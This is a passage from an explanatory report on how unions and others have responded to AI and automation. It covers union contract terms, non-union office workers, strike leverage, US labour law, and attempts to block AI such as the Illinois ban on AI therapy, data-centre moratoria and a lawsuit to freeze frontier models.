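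So severance on this scale would delay some purchases but prevent few. It still has advantages over a promise to consult, because the worker knows the amount in advance and the union doesn't have to prove that the company consulted properly. But it can be hard to establish whether technology caused a job loss. A hotel that installs check-in kiosks and dismisses its receptionists the next day will have trouble denying that the kiosks were the cause. A hotel that installs the kiosks and then stops replacing receptionists who leave may owe nothing, because it hasn't dismissed anyone.

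### How high did the gains reach?

The contracts cover most of the ladder of demands, from notice to something close to a veto.

| Workers | What they sought on technology | Pressure used | Most important gain | What the employer may still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film and TV writers | No AI scripts and no training on their work | 148-day strike in 2023, none in 2026 | Limits on use, and notice of training licenses | Generate material, and license scripts for training |
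| Film and TV actors | Control over replicas and synthetic performers | 118-day strike in 2023, none in 2026 | Consent and pay for replicas | Use synthetic performers that add enough value |
| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers | No full or partial automation | Three-day strike | A ban on full automation | Buy semi-automated equipment |
| Hyundai workers | Agreement before any robot enters | 60 hours of strikes | Consultation and 500 promised hires | Introduce robots after discussion |
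| Politico journalists | Enforcement of existing AI terms | Arbitration | Withdrawal of two tools | Try again with notice and bargaining |
| Las Vegas casino workers | Protection from displacement | Strike threat | Severance | Automate and pay |

A gain's rank isn't a good guide to its value. The port ban ranks highest, but it's worth most if employers would otherwise have built fully automated terminals before 2030. If they wanted only semi-automated cranes, the ban restricts them little and the reported duty to hire matters more. The writers' rule on source material only limits the use of AI, but it directly removes a way for studios to pay writers less.

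Longer strikes didn't reliably produce stronger terms on technology. The dockworkers got the strictest ban after striking for three days, while the writers were out for almost five months. Studios can stockpile films and scripts, but a closed port immediately delays other companies' goods. The dockworkers also had a ban in their old contract and the next president's support, two advantages that most unions trying to negotiate over AI lack.

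Employers refused both of the new vetoes that unions asked for. The dockworkers tried to keep out equipment that still needed people, but failed. The Hyundai union wanted a right to refuse any robot, but won only a right to discuss the consequences. In both cases, employers were willing to pay a good deal more in wages to keep their freedom to introduce new machines. This fits the economic argument that employers value control over technology, and suggests that unions may get more money by demanding a veto than by asking only for money. It is hard to tell from outside whether the unions demanded vetoes for that reason.

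### Did any of this save jobs?

There is no count of the jobs saved by any of these contracts. The writers' and actors' terms may well have preserved some work by making some kinds of replacement more expensive. But film and television employment also depends on how many productions the studios pay for, and rules about who can rewrite a series don't help a writer whose series is never made. Michele Mulroney, the president of the Writers Guild's western branch, said the 2026 contract came "in the face of industry contraction".

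To measure the effect of the rules, a researcher would need similar productions with and without them. Productions outside the union contracts are a flawed comparison because they tend to be smaller and cheaper, and their producers might use more AI for that reason alone. Studios' records of projects they considered making with synthetic performers would be better evidence, but studios have little reason to publish them.

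The ports might eventually provide a better test. Researchers could compare how many workers they need to move a given amount of cargo with how many are needed at ports that are free to automate fully. They would have to allow for differences in trade, land and labour costs. They would also have to know whether the American employers would have automated without the ban, because the ban saves jobs only if it prevents automation that would otherwise have happened.

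At Hyundai, the relevant number will be total employment in the Korean plants once robots become available. The Georgia plant will show what the Atlas robot can do, but comparing it with the Korean plants won't isolate the effect of the unions, because the factories differ in many other ways.

The gains in pay and control are better documented. Actors have a right to refuse a replica, casino workers' contracts specify what they are owed if a machine replaces them, and Politico's journalists got two AI tools withdrawn. But several of the main terms are temporary. In 2030, the writers' contract expires on May 1, the actors' on June 30 and the dockworkers' on September 30, so all three unions will have to negotiate over AI again.

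## Where do union contracts and strikes fall short?

The AI terms that unions have won since 2023 apply only to people with a union contract, and most workers don't have one. Across the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, the share of employees who belong to a union fell from 30 percent in 1985 to 15 percent in 2023/24, according to the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*. The share is about 90 percent in Iceland and more than 60 percent in Sweden and Denmark, but only 5.6 percent in Estonia. Apart from Norway, every country where the share is near or above 50 percent lets unions help run unemployment insurance, so workers there have a reason to join even if they never expect to strike.

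### Office workers without a union

Ten percent of American employees were union members in 2025, but only 5.9 percent of those in private companies were, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). The rate was 0.8 percent in finance, 1.2 percent in insurance, and 1.3 percent in professional and technical services, which include law, accounting and software firms. In transport and warehousing it was 13.6 percent. These rates cover everyone in an industry, including a bank's security guards as well as its analysts. But office staff make up most of the workforce in finance and insurance, so their own rate can't be much higher.

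Researchers disagree about which office workers AI will affect most. Brookings (2025), a Washington think tank, analysed data from OpenAI and found the greatest exposure in better-paid fields that require advanced degrees. Researchers at Columbia University's school of public affairs, SIPA (2026), worry more about administrative and entry-level staff, who they think face more automation and have less institutional protection. Few people in either group have a union, except in government. In the United States, 32.9 percent of public employees are union members, and many of them do clerical work.

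The official rates leave out the self-employed, some of whom AI has already hurt. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites a study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou of freelancers in occupations highly exposed to text and image generators. These freelancers lost both work and earnings after the generators came out, and a strong record of past work didn't protect them. American labour law gives independent contractors no right to collective bargaining, so most of them couldn't have negotiated collectively over these losses.

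Defenders of bargaining can reply that contracts reach beyond union members. Across the OECD, union contracts cover 33.6 percent of employees, more than twice the share who are members. The gap is widest where unions bargain with a whole industry, because the contract then usually covers everyone who works for a firm in the employers' association, union member or not, and some governments extend it to the remaining firms. Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues for industry-wide bargaining partly because high union membership isn't always enough.

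This reply works well for much of western Europe but poorly for the United States, where contracts cover 11.2 percent of employees. Coverage across the OECD has also fallen from 47 percent in 1985. The coverage figure counts contracts regardless of their terms, including some that have expired but still apply. An industry-wide contract can set minimum pay for every clerk without including any term about AI.

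Unions can also grow, but their recent growth has been slow. American unions represented 16.5 million workers in 2025, the most in 16 years and 463,000 more than the year before, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Union membership rose in 2025*. But total employment also grew, so the share of workers represented by a union rose by only about 0.15 percentage points. At that pace, the share would take more than fifty years to reach 20 percent.

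### How common are technology clauses?

Many workers have union contracts with no technology clause, though nobody has a reliable figure for how many. The three best-known counts measure different things.

The largest collection of clauses is *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025), an inventory compiled at the University of California, Berkeley. Kresge reviewed more than 500 American contracts and included provisions from over 175 of them. The inventory is a set of examples meant to inform unions, not a random sample, so it doesn't show that about a third of all contracts deal with technology. It also includes clauses that unions negotiated well before generative AI.

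For *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) had the polling company YouGov interview 1,634 American union members in January and February 2025. Of these, 38 percent thought their contract had at least one provision on electronic monitoring or automated management, such as software that sets schedules or tracks productivity. The most common provision was a duty to notify workers, which 23 percent reported. Forty-two percent didn't know whether their contract had any such provision. So even if every definite answer was right, the share of members with a provision could be anywhere from 38 to 80 percent.

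The survey was about monitoring, so it doesn't show how many contracts protect jobs. Among members whose union had last negotiated in 2021 or earlier, 51 percent reported a provision, compared with 36 percent of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. If unions had been adding AI terms quickly, the newer contracts should have had more. This pattern suggests that members were often thinking of older terms or were mistaken.

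Members with a provision were more likely to feel they had a say over technology. The provision may be the reason, or a more active union may have brought about both. Members whose union had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a provision, and this held when Hertel-Fernandez compared people in the same sector and union. So being willing to strike may help unions win even modest terms on monitoring.

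In a survey of European service-sector unions, 20 percent reported having an agreement on AI. This figure counts unions, not workers, so a union with one agreement at a small insurer could count as much as a union with an agreement for every bank in the country. It also doesn't show what the agreements require, and some may only commit the two sides to further talks.

### Jobs that employers never fill

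Most technology clauses take effect when something happens to a current employee, such as a layoff or a transfer. They do little if the employer stops hiring, and much of the job displacement from AI may be happening this way.

The American economy has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would suggest, according to a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. If white-collar jobs had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019, there would now be about 33.4 million, but the researchers found only 31.9 million (summarised in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so a little under half of the missing jobs existed then, and the rest were projected but never created. The researchers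 concluded that the gap came from employers not hiring rather than from layoffs.

They also warned that AI may not fully explain the decline, because interest rates rose and companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The timing supports this caution, since the decline began about five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few employers could have replaced much office work with it. Job advertisements provide better evidence for AI's role. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. But those differences are small, and some of the same industries had hired heavily in the pandemic.

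Local 34-UNITE HERE, the union for 3,933 clerical and technical workers at Yale University, calls this kind of loss "passive automation" in its report *Artificial University*. The employer gives more of the administrative work to AI and doesn't replace people who quit or retire. Jobs are lost through attrition, but without a deal like the one New York's printers got for accepting it.

Yale committed $150 million to AI over five years and in late 2024 released Clarity, a platform that gives staff access to several commercial chatbots. Tamera Sternberger, who works in fundraising, told the union that she used to spend weeks drafting and revising appeals to donors. Her managers now produce nearly all of that writing with AI, and she moves equipment and sets up rooms for events instead. Another member said at a rally that she was doing the work of three people because Yale doesn't replace people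 who leave (Deminne, 2026, *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs*).

These accounts come from the union and a left-wing newspaper during contract talks, and they are better evidence of changes in the work than of lost jobs. The union had 4,112 members in April 2025, so its membership has fallen by about 4 percent. But Yale also paused hiring that summer as it prepared for a higher federal tax on its endowment, and the membership figures don't show whether posts went unfilled because of the budget or the software. In the union's March 2025 survey, 29 percent of 2,455 members said their department used AI or automation, so AI had probably left many posts unaffected by then.

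Yale's union contract already has a clause that requires the university to give 90 days' notice before introducing technology that could substantially alter members' work. The union says Yale never gave this notice, and has filed a grievance that may go to labour arbitration. Yale maintains that using AI is voluntary, so an arbitrator may have to decide whether a voluntary tool can still substantially alter the work. The union has a reasonable case, since it has collected accounts of mandatory training sessions and of job advertisements that ask for AI skills. But even if the union wins, the clause only entitles it to notice and doesn't require Yale to fill any posts.

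### Could a contract protect people who haven't been hired?

A union would need terms that protect the number of jobs as well as the people in them. Suppose an office employs 100 clerks and 5 percent of them leave each year. Under a ban on layoffs, the office could still shrink to 77 clerks in five years by not replacing them. A staffing minimum of 100 would prevent this, as would a duty to fill each vacancy within, say, 60 days.

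A fixed minimum becomes hard to defend if the amount of work falls, so a union might ask for a ratio instead, such as one clerk for every 2,000 applications. But a ratio removes most of the saving from the software. If each clerk can now handle 4,000 applications, the employer must still pay for twice as many clerks as it needs. Chicago's stonecutters won such a ratio in 1898 but lost it within a few years. An employer would fight hard against the clause or offer a lot of money to remove it, and the current members might well accept.

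Current workers have their own reason to care about hiring, however, because they take on the work of people who leave. The slogan at the Yale rally in October 2026 was "We Can't Keep Up". A union that campaigns over workload might therefore win a staffing minimum, which would also protect future recruits. This works less well if the software takes over the work of the person who left, since the remaining staff then have less to complain about.

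A contract could also reserve certain work for the union's members. At Yale, managers took over Sternberger's writing with the help of AI, so the work arguably moved from a union job to a non-union one. A clause that kept drafting in the union job could apply here even though nobody was dismissed. Yale would presumably answer that the software does the drafting, not the managers, so the clause would have to cover drafting by software too.

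American law allows most of these terms. In 1947 Congress banned unions from making employers pay for work that nobody does, but the Supreme Court read the ban narrowly in 1953 and let printers keep resetting ready-made advertisements.

A union contract can't protect jobs that a different company would have created, though. If a new insurer opens with 50 employees and a lot of AI, where an older one would have needed 500, the 450 missing jobs were never covered by a union. Some of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs are probably of this kind, and very few private office employers had a union to begin with.

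### Strikes when software can do the work

A strike hurts an employer only if it stops the work or makes it much worse. When the printers at Wapping went on strike, the newspapers kept appearing without them. AI could put many office workers in the same position, even without doing their whole job.

Take the imaginary firm whose 100 workers earn $30 an hour, or $24,000 between them for an eight-hour day. Suppose their work brings in $60,000 a day after the firm has paid its other costs. If they strike and everything stops, the firm loses the $60,000 but saves the wages, so it is $36,000 a day worse off. If software can keep a share *s* of the work going, the firm's daily loss is

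60,000 × (1 − *s*) − 24,000.

If software can do 30 percent of the work, the loss halves to $18,000 a day. At 60 percent, the loss is zero and the strikers have no leverage, even though the firm couldn't run on the software permanently. This calculation omits the cost of the software and the loss of customers because of bad service, both of which would make the strike more effective. But it shows why workers can lose their leverage well before they lose their jobs.

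Technology companies can also easily offer to help an employer during a strike. In November 2024, software engineers and other technical staff at the New York Times went on strike just before the presidential election. Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI search company Perplexity, publicly offered to help keep the paper's election coverage available. After people accused him of strike-breaking, he said he had meant to offer technical support on a busy day, not to replace journalists or engineers with AI. There is no sign that the Times accepted.

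Boston University's management considered a similar idea when graduate students struck in 2024. Stan Sclaroff, the dean of arts and sciences, emailed faculty suggestions for keeping classes going, including letting tools such as ChatGPT give feedback on assignments, according to New Labor Forum's *How the U.S. Labor Movement Is Confronting AI*. After an outcry, the university denied that it meant to replace strikers with AI.

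Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, found no evidence that Boston University used AI this way. They reviewed 142 documents on union campaigns there and at Amazon and Starbucks, and found that the technology that weakened strikes was mostly more ordinary than AI. Boston University locked some striking instructors out of the software that held their course materials and grades, so a replacement could have picked up where they left off. When workers at eight Amazon sites struck before Christmas in 2024, the company could move orders to other warehouses, and it used its gig-work app to hire drivers who probably didn't know they were replacing strikers.

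Employers also used technology to stop unions from forming. According to leaked documents, Amazon ranked its Whole Foods stores by their risk of unionising, using data such as staff turnover and calls to human resources. With such a ranking, a company can put pressure on a store, or fix its worst problems, before organisers win much support.

Reiber helped organise the Boston University campaign, and the study deliberately left out the employers' side, so it can't show how common these practices are or how much they mattered. The researchers are careful in what they say about AI, pointing out that an employer able to replace strikers with it would probably have done so before the strike.

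That is true of AI good enough to do the job for years. But an employer might tolerate software that makes frequent mistakes for a month to win a strike, even if it would not rely on it permanently. AI may also make human replacements more useful. In a study of 5,172 customer-support agents that Marciniak cites, AI assistance raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average, and the least experienced agents improved most. Temporary staff who replace strikers are nearly always inexperienced, so AI assistance could probably help an employer restore service faster.

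### Keeping some leverage

A union can bargain early, while the employer still needs the workers, as Hyundai's union did when it struck before any robot had arrived. It can also use its bargaining power now to limit what the employer may do in a future strike. The best example so far is the actors' ban on replacing strikers with their own digital replicas. But early terms tend to be vague, as Hyundai's were, and they expire. If the software improves a great deal during a four-year contract, the union may have to renew its protections with less bargaining power than it had when it won them.

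Unions can choose a moment or a group of workers that the employer can't easily do without. The Times staff struck at election time, when a website failure would have been most embarrassing. That timing corresponds to raising the $60,000 in the earlier example. But an employer with a few weeks' warning can prepare, and most office work has no day when a strike would do as much harm.

Some workers can also use their leverage to help others. UNITE HERE's three branches at Yale have about 9,000 members, including clerks, cooks, cleaners and graduate teachers. Barbara Vereen, a staff director in the clerical branch, said at the October rally that they wanted "three contracts, because we're one union". Clarity can draft a letter to a donor but can't cook dinner for several thousand students, so the clerks' threat is much stronger if the dining halls would close too.

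The other members must then be willing to lose pay over other people's jobs. They may be, since many of them are short-staffed too. It also helps if all the contracts end at about the same time, because most contracts ban strikes until they expire. Amazon's workers face a harder version of this problem, since they have to strike at enough warehouses that the company can't send orders elsewhere.

The remaining option is politics, which doesn't depend on stopping the work. Together with the AFL-CIO, DC 37, New York City's largest municipal union, supports state legislation on AI at work. According to DC 37's *Making AI Work for Labor* (2026), the union's executive director, Henry Garrido, testified to a state senate committee in January 2026 about the deskilling of city staff, with the backing of the union's clerical branch. New York law forbids public employees to strike, so DC 37 has more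 reason than most unions to lobby. A law can also protect people who have no union. But legislators listen to unions partly because of their members, money and campaign workers, and attrition gradually reduces all three.

### What American law allows

American unions have less leverage than unions in some other countries because of three long-standing rules.

Many contracts include a management-rights clause, which reserves decisions to the employer. Such a clause could let the employer introduce AI without negotiating if the labour board goes back to its looser test. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that employers may bargain for these clauses, and a union with little leverage often has to accept one.

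Under a 1938 Supreme Court decision, employers may also hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over pay and conditions, but not for workers who strike over the employer's own violation of labour law. A worker who loses a job to a replacement has a right to return when a suitable vacancy opens. That right is much weaker if software takes over the work, because an employer that can show it has genuinely eliminated the job has no vacancy to offer. A strike might therefore give an employer the chance to introduce automation that it would otherwise have had to negotiate with the union.

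Congress banned most secondary strikes in 1947 and tightened the ban in 1959. A secondary strike pressures a company outside the dispute to stop doing business with the company in it. If call-centre workers strike against a bank, their union can't also call a strike by the technicians at the data centre that runs the bank's chatbot.

The ban has an exception, which could become important, for a company that knowingly takes on strikers' work by arrangement with their employer. Such a company loses its protection as a neutral, and the union may picket it too. Perplexity might have lost that protection if the Times had accepted its offer of help and the help had amounted to doing the engineers' work. It is much less clear that the exception would cover a supplier whose software the employer was already using when the strike began. The ban also doesn't stop Yale's three branches from striking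 together, because their members all work for Yale.

The 1947 Taft-Hartley Act also let states pass "right-to-work" laws, as the Economic Policy Institute notes in a summary of how Congress and the courts weakened bargaining rights. These laws forbid contracts that require everyone a union represents to help pay for it. The union must still represent those who don't pay, so it has less money for organising and strike funds.

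### Proposals to change the law

The main proposal is the Protecting the Right to Organize Act, or PRO Act, which passed the House in 2020 and 2021 but never the Senate. It would ban the permanent replacement of strikers, legalise secondary strikes, and let unions collect fees from everyone they represent, even in right-to-work states. It would also give bargaining rights to many people whom companies now treat as independent contractors. If a new union and an employer couldn't agree on their first contract, arbitrators would write it. Arbitration matters because winning a vote doesn't guarantee a contract. Workers at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island voted for a union in April 2022 and still had no contract when Reiber and colleagues wrote their study.

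The Economic Policy Institute presents the PRO Act as a way to protect workers from AI. After the November 2026 elections, In These Times' *There's Never Been a Better Time to Pass the PRO Act* called on unions to make the incoming Democratic Congress prioritize it. The bill would still need either 60 votes in the Senate or a change to the Senate's rules, and then President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, none of which looks likely soon.

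Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce have fought the bill for years. They object that secondary strikes would harm companies with no part in a dispute, and that arbitrators would impose first contracts without having to live with the results. They also argue that the rule on contractors would make many freelancers lose work or flexibility they value. The objection about freelancers is serious, because some clients would probably stop using them rather than risk having to bargain. The objection to secondary strikes is strong for a café that supplies a struck office, but weaker for a company that supplies the software doing the strikers' work.

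Employers defend permanently replacing strikers by arguing that they can't always find temporary staff to keep a business open. AI weakens this defence, since employers can use software during a strike without offering anyone a permanent job. But AI also makes a ban on permanent replacement less useful to unions. The ban was written with human replacements in mind, and it is unclear whether it would stop an employer from automating a striker's job and leaving it automated.

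The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* suggests, as an incremental step, that Congress state plainly that workers have a right to bargain about AI. This would settle the argument over whether replacing people with software is a core business decision. It would not help workers without a union, so the institute also suggests sectoral bargaining or boards made up of worker, employer and government representatives. The Roosevelt Institute also proposes industry standard boards, which can set minimum terms for a whole industry, including companies with no union members.

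Employers can reasonably object that a large bank and a small credit union would need different rules on AI, and that a board might take years to agree on terms for software that changes every few months. A board could deal with part of this by setting general duties, such as notice and severance, and leaving the details to each workplace. It would have more trouble setting staffing levels for a whole industry. If it set them too high, it could also keep out new companies that need fewer people, and customers would pay higher prices.

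States can't do most of this for private companies, because federal labour law overrides theirs. The Center for American Progress (2025) has drafted proposals for "trigger" laws, which states would pass now but which would take effect only if federal law no longer blocked them. States are free to set rules for their own employees, though, so they could already regulate notice, staffing and unfilled posts for their clerks.

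## What has come of attempts to stop the technology itself?

People without a union can still vote, sue, protest or refuse to use a program. Since 2023 Americans have tried all of these to block AI, sometimes with a union's help and sometimes against one. A few laws now reserve some kinds of work for people. Hundreds of towns and counties have banned or paused data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, but this has delayed only a small part of planned construction.

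Most of these campaigns have aims other than saving jobs. A county that refuses a data centre to protect its water succeeds if it still has enough water, even if the refusal saves no jobs.

### A ban on AI therapy

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for paperwork, such as scheduling and notes, but it can't treat clients or make decisions about their treatment on its own. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Another Illinois law from 2025 requires community college courses to have human instructors.

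The therapy law was meant mainly to protect patients, but also to save jobs. When the state's licensing department announced the law, it said the law would protect the jobs of thousands of qualified mental health workers.

The law has kept some products out of Illinois. The company that makes Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health, stopped offering it there and complained that general chatbots were still free to do harm. People in the state can still tell ChatGPT about their problems, so the law protects therapists' jobs better from software used by licensed clinics than from general chatbots that clients use on their own.

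Nobody has measured whether Illinois therapists have more work because of the ban. Many people who want therapy can't find or afford it, and chatbots might mainly have served them. If so, the ban saves few jobs, and people without a therapist lose the most. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College, users' symptoms of depression fell by about half on average, considerably more than among people on a waiting list. But researchers monitored the conversations, so the trial doesn't show that chatbots sold to the public are safe.

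### Drivers in driverless trucks

The Teamsters want a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and self-driving truck (Bomey, 2026, *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*). The union plainly aims to protect jobs as well as road safety. Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, said that robotaxis are "designed to get rid of the driver". Such a rule allows the technology but removes most of the reason to buy it. The imaginary firm whose workers earn $30 an hour would have to pay $24 an hour for the machine and another $30 for someone to sit beside it.

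California's legislature passed a rule of this kind for heavy trucks in 2023 and again in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it both times. In 2026 the state's motor vehicle department adopted regulations that let companies seek permits to test and deploy heavy trucks without drivers, and the Teamsters sued the department in August, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026). The department still issued its first test permit, to the company Kodiak, within about ten days of the suit (Herger (2026), in *US Drivers’ Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation*).

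The union says the regulations could eventually put around 400,000 people out of work (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). This is a campaigner's estimate with no date, and job losses on that scale would require a great many driverless trucks. Other states are also writing rules as the trucks move from testing to regular use, amid public wariness and more litigation (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*).

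The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out in its op-ed *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) that the Teamsters have adapted to new transport technology since their founding. A man who drove a team of horses could learn to drive a truck, but a driverless truck leaves today's drivers no driving job to move into. The union's position is therefore closer to that of the bottle blowers facing the Owens machine than to that of the printers facing the Linotype.

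### Data centres

The largest campaign by far is local and opposes data centres. About 700 American cities and counties have passed bans or area-wide pauses, and five states have suspended new approvals, according to Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026). On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided on restrictions on data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 41 measures, all but one of which went against data centres. Labor Notes counts 46, of which 45 went against them.

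New York was the first state to act. In July its governor, Kathy Hochul, paused environmental permits for up to a year for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more, though projects that already had all their permits could continue, Construction Dive reported. The state had hardly any data centres to begin with (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*), so it gave up little by pausing permits.

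Many local governments have banned or paused data centres before anyone proposed one there, and Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several. Independence County, Arkansas, banned them through 2031 because its water supply is limited. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year pause after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota.

Officials mostly cite land, water and electricity as their reasons. Labor Notes lists mass layoffs from AI among the protesters' fears, along with higher utility bills and air pollution. But a pause that lets a county write its zoning rules is not an employment policy, so it would be unfair to call it a failure for saving no jobs.

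It is harder to say how much construction the campaign has stopped. Data Center Watch, a research project of the firm 10a Labs, counted 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, as many as in all of 2025 (Stan, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, 2026). In the second quarter it counted 45, worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

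SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts to the industry, gets a much smaller figure. In October it estimated that about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity lay in areas with a local moratorium, but that only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. It expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* explains that most moratoria cover the wrong site or permit, or expire before the developer needs approval.

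Both counts could be right. Data Center Watch includes projects that opponents fought one at a time, and it counts delays as well as defeats, though a project that opens six months late has not been blocked. SemiAnalysis looked only at moratoria. If both counts are roughly accurate, residents' opposition to particular projects achieves more than general bans do.

State action could change this. Texas froze environmental permits for data centres on September 21, and the October estimate excludes Texas. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), from the same firm, calls a long Texas freeze the biggest risk to the firm's forecast, because the state accounts for nearly 30 percent of the 62 gigawatts the firm expects the country to add in 2028. The freeze could end soon after the state's grid operator reports in December, and some projects could absorb that delay.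 It could also last until late summer 2027, which would be much harder on developers.

Even a successful ban does very little for office workers in the same county, because their employers can use AI that runs in another state. Blocking data centres could protect office jobs only by making computing scarce enough to raise its price everywhere. If computing made up a quarter of the cost of the $24 machine, the price of computing would have to double before the imaginary firm had no reason to replace its $30 workers. Delaying 2.3 gigawatts of data centres won't raise the price that much. A long freeze in several large states might raise it somewhat, but hospitals and researchers would have to pay more too.

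### Unions on both sides

Building data centres takes many electricians and plumbers. An apprentice in Columbus, Ohio, told Labor Notes that data centres made up 60 percent of her local union's work. North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of 14 trades, signed deals in 2026 with Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm BlackRock that fund union apprenticeships and increase union hiring on their sites. In return, the companies get political help. Union officers encourage members to attend county hearings in their work clothes.

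Unions and AI companies have also formed a joint group to work with governments on standards for data centres (Nichols 2026, *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*). Bomey describes one such partnership, which includes the electrical workers' and plumbers' unions, as an effort to fight moratoria.

The national leaders of the flight attendants, the office and professional employees and National Nurses United want limits on data centres. Jobs are a major concern for them, as Labor Notes reports that they mostly want to fight the use of AI for automation, surveillance and union-busting. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes a split between blue-collar and white-collar workers. *Some Nevada unions love data centers* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that some unions in the state want more projects while others want a moratorium. The organiser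 Stephen Lerner says in Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026) that unions have to choose a side now.

Each side's position makes sense for its members, since electricians get the construction work and office staff bear the risk from the AI that the finished buildings will run. But the electricians' jobs end when a building is finished, unless another one follows, and conditions can be poor. Members of nine local unions told Labor Notes about problems on the sites, including 58-hour weeks, and the Columbus apprentice said there were almost no fully trained electricians to teach her.

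The opposition has made the building trades more valuable to the companies. Developers who used to demand tax breaks now offer money. One promised $110 million for schools and amenities in return for a 2,100-acre site in Maryland, but local politicians shelved the plan. Jacobin argues that the trades could now demand safety, job protection and a share of the profits. If they did, they would be bargaining with leverage created by other people's attempts to block the technology.

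### The suit to halt frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs' announcement, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), names bioweapons and cyberattacks, and the lawsuit does not aim to protect jobs. The complaint relies heavily on warnings by the companies' own executives.

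The suit uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop business practices that are unlawful or unfair. The complaint lists five allegedly unlawful practices, including building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As of the day after the suit was filed, no company had filed a response and no court had ruled.

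The plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which this law requires of any private party that sues. California's Supreme Court made that easier in 2023, when it ruled that an organisation may count staff time it had to divert to deal with the practice as such a loss. It will be harder to persuade a state judge to halt research at five of the largest companies in the country when Congress has not chosen to.

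Even a complete freeze on better models would leave the existing ones in use. They can already do a good deal of office work, so employers could go on replacing people with them for years. Over time a freeze would protect the jobs that only a better model could do, which may be a large number, but this would be a side effect of a measure argued for on safety grounds.

### Refusal, sabotage and violence

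Quiet refusal at work seems to be common. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, surveyed 1,600 American office workers and executives for a 2025 report, and 31 percent of the employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. The survey counted simply declining to use the tools as sabotage, so the word makes the behavior sound worse than it was. One person's refusal doesn't achieve much if a colleague uses the software instead, and it may get the refuser dismissed. A whole department could refuse with more effect, but it would then be acting much like a union.

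From 1972, Canada's postal workers' union asked the public to boycott the new postal codes, because people working with the automated sorting system earned much less than hand sorters had, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank. The boycott didn't stop the codes, but after a strike in 1975 the union won a contract that defined technological change, required notice of it and protected the jobs of the workers affected. Management began ignoring these terms almost at once, and workers had to hold unofficial strikes across the country to get even imperfect protections.

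Most attacks on machines have been on robotaxis, and protecting jobs was rarely the evident motive. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters who wanted fewer cars and better public transport repeatedly immobilised robotaxis without damaging them. California's regulators let robotaxi companies expand that August anyway. Two months later a car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, hit and dragged a pedestrian, and the state suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year.

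A crowd burned a Waymo car in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024, and people at protests against immigration raids burned several more in Los Angeles in June 2025. Waymo withdrew from the affected streets and later returned.

A few people have attacked or threatened individuals. In April 2026 someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Days later an attacker threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt in either case. Police arrested a man for the second attack, and prosecutors linked it to a fear that AI would destroy humanity. Groups campaigning to pause AI condemned the violence, which could damage their cause.

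No company is known to have slowed its work on AI because of these attempts. Sabotage would also achieve less than it did in 1811. Breaking a knitting frame stopped its production, but a company can run copies of an AI model in many buildings at once.

### The case for blocking

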